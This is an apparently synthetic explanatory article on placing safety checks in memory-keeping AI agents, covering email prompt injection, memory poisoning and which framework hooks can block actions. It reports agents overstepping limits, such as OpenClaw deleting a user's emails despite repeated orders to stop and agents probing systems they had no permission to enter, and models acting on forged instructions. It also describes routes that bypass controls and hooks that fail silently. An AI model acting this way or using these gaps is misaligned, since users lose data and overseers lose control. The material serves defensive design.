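# Where to place safety checks in an AI agent that keeps memory

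## Agent loops, persistent state and safety checks

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it read files and web pages, run commands, send messages and save notes for later. The software runs the model repeatedly. Each time, it gives the model text, carries out the action the model proposes and adds the result to the text. This cycle is called the agent loop, and the text the model reads at a given step is called the context. A safety check examines content or actions as they pass through the loop and can stop them. Designers can put checks at several points, and the choice matters because, for example, a check that runs after an email has been sent cannot stop it.

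An assistant might read a user's email, remember facts about the user and send email on the user's behalf. A stranger could email the user and claim, in the middle of ordinary business text, that the user wants all invoices forwarded to an address outside the company, even though the user has never said this.

### One turn of the loop

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a working loop, the one inside its coding agent Codex. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes most of the steps below; agents with long-term memory add the storing step. For the email assistant, a turn runs like this:

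1. The software assembles the context. In Codex this includes the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do and the user's message. The email assistant would add some of what it remembers about the user.
2. The software sends the context to the model, which generates either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as "open the inbox, newest 20 messages".
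3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the context. At this point the stranger's message becomes part of what the model reads.
5. The model reads the longer context and proposes another call, and so on, perhaps hundreds of times.
6. Somewhere along the way the agent may store something: "User wants invoices forwarded to this address."
7. The model produces a message with no tool call in it. The turn ends and the user sees the reply.

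The model only produces text and has no direct access to the mailbox. An ordinary program controls how that text is used, so the natural place for a check is between steps 2 and 3.

Context also accumulates. Codex keeps the old prompt intact at the front of each new one, partly because this makes the model cheaper to run, and it carries the history into the user's next turn. So the model rereads the stranger's message at every later step until the context grows too long and the software compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter summary. In Codex, part of that summary is an encrypted item, which a check on the user's machine cannot read.

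### What lasts, and who can change it

Context is the shortest-lived kind of state. It normally starts over with each session (one continuous run of the agent), and anyone whose words reach the model can change it.

Codex keeps each conversation in a database. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026), these conversations survive restarts, and users can resume them, copy them into a new branch or roll them back. Resuming a week-old conversation can bring back the emails it contained.

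Long-term memory is a store that an agent can use in later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide it into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures the agent can load and follow. They identify four ways content enters the store. Text in the context may tell the agent to remember something. The developer's instructions may tell the model to save whatever seems relevant. Compaction may write its summary to memory. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure without being asked. In the last three cases, the model's judgment affects what the agent stores, so an outsider with no access to the store can still change it by writing text that the model selects for storage.

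Agents also differ in how they retrieve memories. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session. They report that OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. However, *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, from the newsletter codepointer, describes OpenClaw as loading its memory files automatically into later sessions. Anyone who wants to check memory reads in such a system should find out which method their own installation uses.

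An agent's skill files hold procedures, and its instruction files hold standing rules. Both last until someone edits them. *ActPlane* (2026) examined instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found that 64% of the files' statements were policies. An agent with write access to the project folder can edit these files, though developers may think of them as their own. Hermes creates skill files itself, and Dash and colleagues found that nothing inspects the content before the agent saves it.

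Finally, outside systems (the mailbox, shared drives, websites) outlast every session, and anyone with an email address can add to an inbox. Agents can also use these systems as memory when nobody intended it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately gave agents harmful goals. Some of those agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files, even with the dedicated memory switched off.

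### Harm with an attacker, and harm without one

The stranger's email is an attempt at indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who controls only a web page, document or email that the agent will read during ordinary work. This outsider cannot see or edit the memory store, change the developer's instructions or pose as the user, and does not know which model is running.

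An attack can also succeed with text that doesn't look like an order, such as a false statement about what the user wants, if the agent saves it as a fact. Causing an agent to store content that harms its behaviour later is called memory poisoning. One successful write can be enough, because the record may return in later sessions with no further effort from the attacker.

Criminals have started sending this sort of mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices that contained invisible text meant for email agents.

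*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 worked, or about 3%. Every model failed some of the time, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models are more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. This is real progress, but an attacker who can send email every day can make more than 15 attempts.

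Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she said so. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails. She typed several orders to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails.

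*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) lists other failures of this kind. An agent that encounters a missing file or an error page can start probing systems it has no permission to enter, and a model that prioritizes completing its task may use methods its owner would never have approved.

### Five places for a check

The value of a safety check depends on what it can observe, when it runs and what it can still prevent, and improving one of these can weaken another. Suppose an agent asks to run a script that opens a network connection. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor on tool calls observes only the actions the agent declares, so it would detect the request to run the script but might miss the connection. A monitor closer to the operating system would detect the connection, though it may have less information about the agent's reason for making it.

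A check must run before an action to prevent harm rather than only report it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts each system call, a program's request to the core of the operating system, before the system carries it out, so a refused operation never happens. Even after blocking an action, Kairos has to notify the agent, because otherwise the agent would continue as if the action had succeeded.

| Check | When it runs | What it can see | What it can still prevent in the email example |
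|---|---|---|---|
| Entry check | Before outside content joins the context | The message and its sender | The model reading the false statement |
| Action check | Before a tool call runs | The tool and its inputs, such as the recipient | An invoice leaving the company |
| Write check | Before a record enters memory | The proposed record, plus its origin if the software kept track | The false preference reaching later sessions |
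| Read check | Before a stored record returns to the context | The record and the current task | An old falsehood influencing today's work |
| Reply check | Before the user receives the final answer | The text of the answer | A misleading answer, but not an email already sent |

An entry check would not have helped Yue, because the deletions did not depend on a malicious message in her inbox. An action check on deletions could have saved her emails. An action check could also stop the forwarded invoice, because it can block a call regardless of why the model proposed it. The reply check is weaker than it may look, because a hijacked agent can do the damage and then give its user a normal answer. The competition scored attackers on concealment as well as harm for this reason.

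Action checks and write checks overlap when the agent saves memories through a tool call. But the software may also write to memory during compaction without the model requesting it, and a designer who checks only tool calls could miss that write.

### The reference monitor

Computer security dealt with a similar problem half a century ago. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The worry was that a malicious user with legitimate access could write programs to get at everything else. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do.

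The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed how an existing Honeywell system failed to meet these conditions. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the system suspended that restriction while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. One could call the operating system itself the monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to test fully.

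*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For an agent, the comparable moments are loading memory at the start of a session, resuming an old conversation and compaction. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, since authority can change between the check and the use (the time-of-check to time-of-use gap).

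Current agents have gaps by this standard. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the built-in command tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Complete mediation also requires reliably identifying who is behind each request, which is difficult for agents in a way it mostly was not for older programs. The model cannot dependably distinguish the user's words from a stranger's when both are in its context. If it proposes forwarding an invoice, the call carries the user's authority even if the idea came from the stranger. A program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

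*Agenra* (2026) applies the reference monitor to agents fairly directly. The agent proposes tool calls, and a monitor checks each one before it runs. The agent cannot change the policy or issue its own approvals. The monitor is meant to block a forbidden call even if the agent proposes it deliberately, whether the cause is an attacker or a misbehaving model.

Other designs let a second language model make some of the decisions. AgentBouncer does this for requests that its prepared rules do not cover, and it reuses those decisions for the rest of the run. This approach gives wide coverage, but it is hard to reconcile with Anderson's demand for complete testing and Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered results. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that a model acting as the check is itself still open to prompt injection.

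### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never forward invoices to outside addresses." Anthropic found that safety instructions improved how its Claude Mythos 5.1 model handled harmful requests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on workplace tasks that risked breaking company policy, and adding the policy to the prompt cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7%. But the rate still ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model. Part of the problem was missing information. For example, a model cannot keep files away from contractors if nothing it reads identifies the recipient as one.

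Agents follow such rules even less reliably under pressure. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), simulated employees pushed agents to ignore regulations. Appeals to urgency reduced compliance in eight of twelve models, even when the instructions explicitly warned against this kind of pressure.

Models also sometimes act on a claim they have recognized as forged. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) recorded 509 cases in which models carried out an action because of a forged claim. In 25 of them, the model stated that the claim was forged and acted on it anyway in the same response. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act once they had detected the forgery, so the weakness varies by model.

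The rule in the prompt does badly against Anderson's conditions. It sits in the same text as the attacker's message, so the attacker can argue against it. Compaction can delete it, as Yue discovered. Nothing forces the model to apply it before each action, and nobody can test a large language model on every input it might receive. *From Alignment to Access Control* calls this kind of governance a "Pretty Please" request, which seems accurate.

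A monitor outside the model can also fail, because it enforces only the policy it was given and relies on whatever facts it can look up. Agenra's threat model includes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor follows its rules correctly. The email assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its policy allows invoices to go to any address the user has approved, and the monitor looks up approved addresses in the agent's long-term memory. If the stranger's claim is already stored there, the action check will run before the email is sent, as designed, and approve it.

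## Listing every read, write and action, and finding which are checked

The stranger's address gets past the monitor because nothing examined the record when the agent stored it. A designer can find gaps like this by making an inventory of the loop:

1. Draw the loop as it actually runs. Include what happens when a session starts, when the user resumes an old conversation, when the software compacts the context and when the session closes.
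2. Mark every point where data enters the context, leaves the agent or goes into storage.
3. For each point, write down which check runs there, what information it receives, and whether it can block the data or only report it.
4. Try to get something forbidden past each check. Then look in the mailbox and the memory store, because the check's own log may be wrong.

Suppose a developer has given the email assistant a filter on the user's messages, a rule that the user must approve each outgoing email, and a filter on the final answer. That sounds fairly safe, but the inventory looks like this:

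| Point in the loop | Where the data goes | Check | What the check receives | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User types a request | Into the context | Message filter | The request | Yes |
| Software loads instructions and tool descriptions | Into the context | None | – | – |
| Software loads remembered facts | Into the context | None | – | – |
| Inbox tool returns emails | Into the context | None | – | – |
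| Agent fetches a web page | Out, then into the context | None | – | – |
| Agent sends an email | Out | User approval | Recipient and text | Yes |
| Agent deletes or files an email | Into the mailbox's stored state | None | – | – |
| Agent saves a fact with its memory tool | Into storage | None | – | – |
| Software compacts the context | Into storage and back into the context | None | – | – |
| Software saves the conversation | Into storage | None | – | – |
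| User receives the final answer | Out | Answer filter | Text of the answer | Yes, but earlier actions stand |

Three of the eleven points have a check, and the stranger's message reaches memory without passing through any of them. The first check comes when the user is asked to approve the outgoing invoice. The user sees a recipient and some text there, but nothing shows that the address came from a stranger.

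Some empty rows are acceptable, such as the one for opening the inbox, which changes nothing outside the agent. But fetching a web page can send private data out in the address the agent requests, so tools that only read belong in the inventory too.

### Where frameworks let developers attach checks

Most developers build on an existing framework, and adding a check is much easier where the framework already has a place for one.

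OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes four kinds of control in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Input guardrails examine only what the user gives the first agent in a workflow, output guardrails examine the final answer, and tool guardrails run before and after a tool call. Approvals pause the run until a person or a policy decides. By default, input guardrails run alongside the model instead of before it. Despite their name, they never examine an email that the agent opens later. To catch the stranger's message, the developer needs a tool guardrail on the inbox tool's output, which can replace the email with a rejection notice before the model reads it.

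According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails cover function tools, which developers define in their own code, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches. For shell commands, OpenAI points developers to approvals.

LangChain, another widely used framework, lets developers run their own code before the agent starts, after it finishes, and around each model or tool call. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes a built-in filter for personal information that by default checks the user's messages but not tool results, though developers can change either setting. With these defaults, the email assistant would scan its owner's messages but not the emails strangers send. LangChain also has a built-in approval step for any tools the developer names, such as the one that sends email.

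NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can attach to a LangChain agent. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* places input checks before every model call and output checks after it, including calls in the middle of a task. An input check can therefore examine the newest tool result before the model reads it, and an output check can examine a proposed tool call before the software runs it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses hooks, which are commands, web requests or model prompts that run at named events. A hook on the PreToolUse event can deny a tool call before it runs. SkillsMP's *Hooks Documentation*, a copy of the event table, lists PostToolUse hooks as able only to give feedback and InstructionsLoaded hooks as unable to block. So a hook on InstructionsLoaded could record that a tampered instruction file had entered the context, but could not keep it out.

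| Point in the loop | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Input guardrail | Hook before the agent starts | UserPromptSubmit |
| Tool result | Tool guardrail, function tools only | Hook around the tool call | PostToolUse, cannot block |
| Tool call | Tool guardrail or approval | Hook around the tool call, or approval | PreToolUse |
| Final answer | Output guardrail | Hook after the agent finishes | Stop |
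| Memory write by tool call | Same as any tool call | Same as any tool call | Same as any tool call |
| Memory write by the software | Custom storage code for history | None listed | None listed |

The last row has the weakest coverage, because none of the three lists a general hook that runs before every memory write. A developer can get most of that coverage by making each save a tool call. An example research agent from OpenAI saves lasting findings through a dedicated tool, `save_research_finding`, and a developer could add a check to a tool like that. In Claude Code, a PreToolUse hook can check calls to an outside memory server if the agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

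Such a hook can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic explains that a hook meant to cover every tool on a memory server needs a wildcard at the end of its pattern. The pattern `mcp__memory` matches no tool, so the hook never runs. If a hook itself depends on an MCP server that is not connected, the hook reports an error and the action goes ahead. Neither failure would show on the developer's drawing, so the inventory needs its fourth step.

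Memory that the software writes automatically is harder to check. OpenAI's *Agent memory* describes a feature for agents that run in a sandbox. When the session closes, a model extracts notes from the conversation, which can include tool results, and an agent merges them into memory files. At the start of a later run, the SDK inserts a short summary of these files into the developer's prompt. Developers can switch off reading or writing, but OpenAI describes no guardrail on either. The stranger's sentence could therefore arrive in an email, which is about the least trustworthy text in the context, and later appear in the developer's instructions.

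### History saved before the check has finished

A check can stop a run and still leave the offending message in storage, where a later run will load it. In the TypeScript version of the Agents SDK, according to OpenAI's *Sessions*, an ordinary run saves the user's input and the model's output together when it ends. If the answer streams to the user as the model writes it, the SDK saves the input first and adds the output later, so a check still running when the input is saved is examining text already in the history.

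The Python version of OpenAI's *Sessions* describes storing everything new after each run, including tool calls. OpenAI's *Releases* lists a fix, made by October 2025, that undoes changes to the stored history when a guardrail stops a run. Before that, a blocked message could evidently remain in the conversation. Anyone using either version should trigger each guardrail on purpose and then check what was stored.

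Approvals have a similar side effect, because both OpenAI and LangChain save the state of a paused run so that a person can answer later. By the time the user sees the proposed email, the stranger's message may already be in that saved state, and refusing to send the invoice does not remove it.

Developers who use the OpenAI SDK can put their own check in this position by supplying the code that stores the history and adding a check to the function that saves items or the one that retrieves them. The TypeScript version also accepts a function that receives the stored history and the new input just before the model call, which would serve as a read check.

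Streaming also causes trouble at the output end of the loop, because text may reach the user before a check has examined all of it. LangChain's filter for personal information therefore holds back the last 128 characters of each block until more text arrives. If a piece of personal information is longer than that, its beginning can reach the user before the filter recognizes it.

### Measuring which actions a control reaches

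Documentation lists where a check should run. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured which actions some real controls examined. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and defines eight arrangements, the first with no control. The others use gateways (programs that sit between an agent and its tool servers), checks inside the agent's own software, or a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

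For the measurements, the researchers used a fixed script of 15 actions covering four of the routes: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to a program on the same machine, operations such as file writes that the agent's software performs directly, and direct network connections. No language model took part, so every run performed the same actions. An independent sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. They counted an action as checked if it passed through the control, bypassed if it took effect without doing so, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

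Each control also had to block one forbidden action before the run could begin. Otherwise, if a control had started but was not yet working, every action would have appeared to bypass it. Developers could take the same precaution when testing their own inventories.

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight arrangements with an agent called Pi. They also ran one of them with OpenClaw and got identical counts. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, agentgateway, Pi's permission system, and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel.

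A gateway alone examined only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct network access as well stopped two more actions. Pi's own permission checks covered both kinds of tool call, which accounted for seven of the 15 actions. Putting a gateway in front of Pi added information about some calls but did not increase the number of actions checked. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials, took effect without a policy check.

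ActPlane's results were close to the reverse. It examined seven of the 15 actions, allowed six and killed one, an attempt to start another process. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type its hooks did not cover. On these counts, ActPlane and Pi's permission checks together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though no run combined them.

The two positions also provide different information. A kernel control receives file paths and network destinations but not message content, so it could detect that the email assistant had connected to the mail server but not who was getting the invoice. A gateway or permission check on the mail tool receives the recipient. A designer who wants to catch both hidden connections and wrong recipients needs checks in both positions. Few products offer kernel controls. Gateways were the largest group among the systems the researchers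 classified, and ActPlane was the only one they found that enforces policy in the kernel.

The script did not run the remaining 11 routes, so the analysis of them rests on reasoning. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 routes bypass every control above the kernel. These include direct file operations, scheduled jobs, and background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended. If the agent's software writes a memory file by itself, that write would probably bypass these controls too.

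At least one of these classifications looks too strict. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file edits as an example of an operation that checks inside the agent cannot inspect. But according to Anthropic's documentation, PreToolUse hooks run on every tool call except one that ends the conversation, and they can match the Edit tool by name, so a developer should be able to block an edit before it happens. Toyoda and colleagues classified Claude Code from its documentation without running it, and they measured only whether a control examined an action, not whether it made the right decision.

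### The case for a single check on the reply

One could avoid the work of covering every point by checking once, at the end. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) holds back the agent's final answer while a small safety model judges the whole run, including the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the draft answer. If the model judges the run unsafe, the user does not receive the answer.

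They chose this position mainly to limit delay. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, one after another, and checking each would slow the agent noticeably. Frameworks also offer different hooks, as the comparison above shows, but the common ones all have a point just before the reply where a check can run. A judge with the full record can also detect a harmful pattern spread over several steps that each look innocent.

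Liu and colleagues tested the idea on an OpenClaw agent, using versions of the safety model with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The larger one did better:

| Test | Unsafe answers with no check | With the 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of hidden prompts, tool descriptions and similar information | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| Attacks on personal agents | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
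| Harmful financial operations | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Two existing safety models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, stopped none of the leaks in the first test. In the second, Llama Guard did slightly better than AgentDoG 1.5, leaving 14 unsafe answers.

By the time the agent drafts its answer, its tool calls and memory writes have taken effect, so a check on the reply comes too late to stop them. Liu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their tests by keeping only cases in which blocking the final answer could still prevent the harm as they scored it. They kept only 35 cases from the benchmark of attacks on personal agents, because many of the original attacks did their damage earlier. The results therefore describe the situations that suit a reply check best.

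The financial test is still doubtful because it counts a case as unsafe if the answer indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. If a tool call had already moved the money, withholding the answer would improve the score, but the user would not be told about the transfer.

For the email assistant, a reply check could stop an answer that revealed a password to someone who should not have it, but it could not remove the false preference from memory. Even if the check withheld the answer, the run might still enter future memories if the software builds them from saved conversations.

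Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reply check cannot fully prevent harm from earlier side effects, and they recommend adding permission rules, selective checks on tool calls, and human approval for high-risk actions. They do not deal separately with memory writes, but the same reasoning applies to them.

Their argument about delay is sound for the kind of model they use. They report that the model starts its output in well under a second on average. But the larger version writes about 380 to 490 tokens (word fragments) per verdict at roughly 0.02 seconds each, so a complete verdict takes around 8 to 10 seconds. Checking 50 tool calls this way would add seven minutes or more.

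A check can be faster than that. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) examines every action before it runs, using 170 rules that typically add a few milliseconds of delay. It can pass ambiguous cases to a language model. It also tracks sequences of actions, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and uploading the result, so it can detect a pattern across steps before the agent gives its final answer. The rules gave the expected verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios that Yang compiled. They reached 96.7% on another 630, but Yang had patched the rules by then and does not present this as a test on unseen cases.

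Rules like these are better suited to shell commands than to invoices. A command that deletes a whole disk is recognizable from its text, but the check has to look up or ask whether an address belongs to a supplier. The email assistant could reasonably use fast rules on every call and the slow model only for sending, deleting and saving to memory. With three such actions in a turn of 50 calls, the extra wait would be about half a minute.

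## How the order of checks changes the chance of harm

Even a fast, accurate check cannot catch dangerous content that arrives after it runs. On Monday, the email assistant reads the stranger's message and saves the record "User wants invoices forwarded to this address." On Tuesday, in a new session, the user asks it to deal with the March invoice. A designer could place a single check at any of four points in this sequence.

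### Four orders for one message

Suppose the check runs on Tuesday before the software loads memory, so the order is check, memory read, action. The check can refuse requests, but it receives only the user's request, which is innocent, so it allows it. The software then loads the false preference, the model proposes forwarding the invoice, and no check examines the proposal.

If the check is moved later, so that it runs after the memory read and before the action, it can examine the request, the retrieved record and the proposed email together, and it can stop the invoice from being sent. But the record stays in memory and is retrieved again on Wednesday, so the check has to succeed every time this happens. It also has to reject an address that the user appears to have chosen.

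The designer could act on Monday instead. In a write-then-check order, the assistant saves the record and a scan examines it later, perhaps overnight. The scan has the full record and can compare it with the rest of memory. It can delete the record, but any session that starts before the scan finishes can still use the record. The assistant may also have copied the claim into other records before the scan finishes.

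If the check runs before the write, it examines the proposed record before any later session can load it. It may also have the original email, if the software passes it along. Rejecting the record once keeps it out of Tuesday's session and every later one. However, the stranger's message is still in Monday's context, so the agent could forward an invoice that day.

*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared checks before and after the memory read. The agent was given simulated household tasks and a planted memory containing a hazardous request, such as putting a credit card in a microwave. With no check, the agent carried out the request every time. Checking the user's message before the memory read made no difference. Checking retrieved memories reduced the rate of hazardous actions to zero, as did a rule-based check on proposed tool calls.

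The result of zero for the tool-call check overstates its protection, because its rules closely fitted the benchmark's hazards. The agent also finished the legitimate part of its task safely in 89.6% of cases with that check, compared with 100% with the memory check. The poison had probably disrupted the agent's plan before the tool-call check ran. Xiao and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar loss with injected instructions.

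There is also a theoretical reason to check after the memory read, when more information is available. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares checks by how often they miss a violation and how often they block a harmless action. For any given miss rate, the best possible check with more information blocks no more harmless actions than the best possible check with less, because it can ignore the extra information.

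Real checks don't always make good use of the information they receive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action check that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When its developers added tool results and the agent's own messages to that input, the check got worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Ray found large differences in how well models use information about where an instruction came from. Each test pair contained the same action, instructed once by the user and once by an untrusted tool result. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized action the higher risk score in about 97% of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

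### What MemoryDojo measured

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how one poisoned tool result affects an agent's later sessions. They built 155 runs, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks, such as creating a calendar event or refunding a payment. Each task is a separate session with a fresh context. The software puts retrieved memories before the user's request, the agent does the task, and the memory system then processes a record of the session.

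The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result, normally in the first session. The text is meant to make the agent do something specific, such as transfer $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel.

The tests covered five memory systems, including Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and A-MEM, which keeps a note about each session and links it to related notes. The table covers the 93 runs that stay within one kind of work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. For the optimized poison, a second model repeatedly rewrote the text to suit the memory system, using results from a separate test environment.

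| Rate | What it measures | Mem0 | A-MEM | Mem0, optimized poison | A-MEM, optimized poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Runs in which some trace of the poison entered memory | 60.75% | 98.92% | 77.42% | 97.85% |
| Immediate action | Runs in which the agent obeyed the poison in the session where it first read it | 20.97% | 25.27% | 9.68% | 19.35% |
| Retrieval | Later tasks for which memory returned some of the poison | 56.70% | 89.84% | 71.65% | 93.37% |
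| Action after retrieval | Share of those tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | 13.93% | 23.39% | 29.33% | 47.13% |
| Harm per later task | All later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | 7.90% | 21.02% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Harm per run | Runs with at least one such later task | 14.52% | 45.70% | 39.78% | 70.97% |

With ordinary poison, Mem0 returned the poison in 56.70% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 13.93% of those, or 7.90% of all later tasks. A-MEM's overall rate was almost three times as high because it returned the poison more often and the agent was more likely to act on it.

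Optimizing the poison raised Mem0's rate to the level A-MEM had with ordinary poison. The optimized text survived storage in Mem0 more often and was about twice as effective once retrieved. A-MEM already stored and retrieved ordinary poison almost as often as it could, so nearly all of its increase came from the agent obeying more often. In both systems, the agent acted on the optimized poison less often in the session when it arrived, so a designer who tested only that session would have concluded that the optimized attack was weaker.

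These rates also depend on what else is in memory. In runs that mixed several kinds of work, Mem0's rate of harm per later task fell from 6.43% to 2.58% when memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. For Letta, another of the five systems, the rate fell from 14.29% to zero. Retrieval had to select from old memories as well as new ones, so a test that starts with an empty memory may overstate the risk to a long-standing user.

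Trojan Hippo Bench compares write, read and action checks on the same attack. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, but their rates allow a rough estimate of what a check in each position might achieve.

### From one session to twenty

Suppose the email assistant runs for 20 more sessions, and each has a 7.9% chance of a harmful action regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.921^20, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one harmful action is about 81%.

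Ray gives the general formula for the chance of harm. If each of *n* sessions has a chance *q* of producing a harmful attempt, and a check misses a share *m* of attempts, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − *qm*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The formula holds only if sessions are independent of one another and misses are too.

The figures below are illustrative. They use MemoryDojo's 7.9% but invent the miss rates of the checks.

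| Arrangement | Chance of harm over 20 later sessions |
|---|---|
| No check | 81% |
| Write check that misses 10% of payloads | 8% |
| Action check that misses 10% of attempts, independently each time | 15% |
| Action check that always misses the same 10% of payloads | 8% |
| Write check and action check, with all misses independent | 1.5% |
| Write check and action check that miss the same 10% of payloads | 8% |

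The write check prevents harm more often than an action check with independent misses because it screens each payload only once. If it rejects the record, all 20 sessions are safe. The action check has to catch the payload every time the agent tries to act on the record, and one miss is enough for harm. If the action check always misses the same payloads, repeated attempts don't help the attacker, and the two checks are equally effective. Using both then adds no protection, because the payloads that pass the write check also pass the action check.

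A 10% miss rate would be very good for a person approving emails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their normal permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated action check blocked 89% of the same commands. If the email assistant's user were no more attentive than these testers, asking for approval would lower the 81% only to about 76%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

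### Why the harm clusters

The results from MemoryDojo contradict the assumption that sessions are independent. Its 93 runs had an average of 7.6 later sessions, each with a 7.9% chance of harm. If sessions were independent, harm would occur in about 47% of runs, or 43% after allowing for the mix of short and long runs. Yang and colleagues observed harm in 14.52% of runs. The harmful tasks were concentrated in a few runs, averaging about four per affected run, and about seven with Letta.

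One reason is that Mem0 stored no trace of the poison in 39% of runs, so nothing could carry over to later sessions. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because if all the harm occurred in the other 61% of runs, independently within them, it would still affect about 36% of all runs.

Differences in retrieval do not seem to explain much either. If runs with and without stored poison had similar lengths, Mem0 returned the surviving poison in about 93% of later tasks. Most of the clustering must therefore come from what the agent did after retrieval, repeatedly obeying the record in some runs and ignoring it in others. Some stored traces may have been harmless, since the storage rate includes fragments that keep only part of the original meaning.

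An agent that obeys a poisoned instruction may also reinforce it in memory. The memory system processes a record of each session, including the harmful action, and can store new copies of the instruction. In 21% of the tasks for which Mem0 returned poison, it returned both an original record and a later copy. With optimized poison, the share rose to 42%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

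Clustering reduces the share of users who suffer any harm, but it makes an early check relatively more valuable. If the agent makes four harmful attempts in each run, a write check that misses 10% of payloads would fail in 10% of runs, while an action check that independently misses 10% of attempts would let at least one through in 34%. Applied to the 14.52% of Mem0 runs with harm, these rates would leave about 1.5% of all runs harmed with the write check and about 5% with the action check. These figures are again illustrative and leave out the first session. In about a fifth of Mem0 runs, the agent followed the payload in that session, before anything entered memory, so only the action check could have helped.

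A second check helps more when it catches violations the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of violations and either can block, the combined miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 10% under Ray's bounds. Giving the checks different information should reduce the overlap in what they miss. For example, Claude Code scans tool results for injected instructions before the model reads them, and its action check never receives those results, so injected text that the scan misses cannot directly reach the action check.

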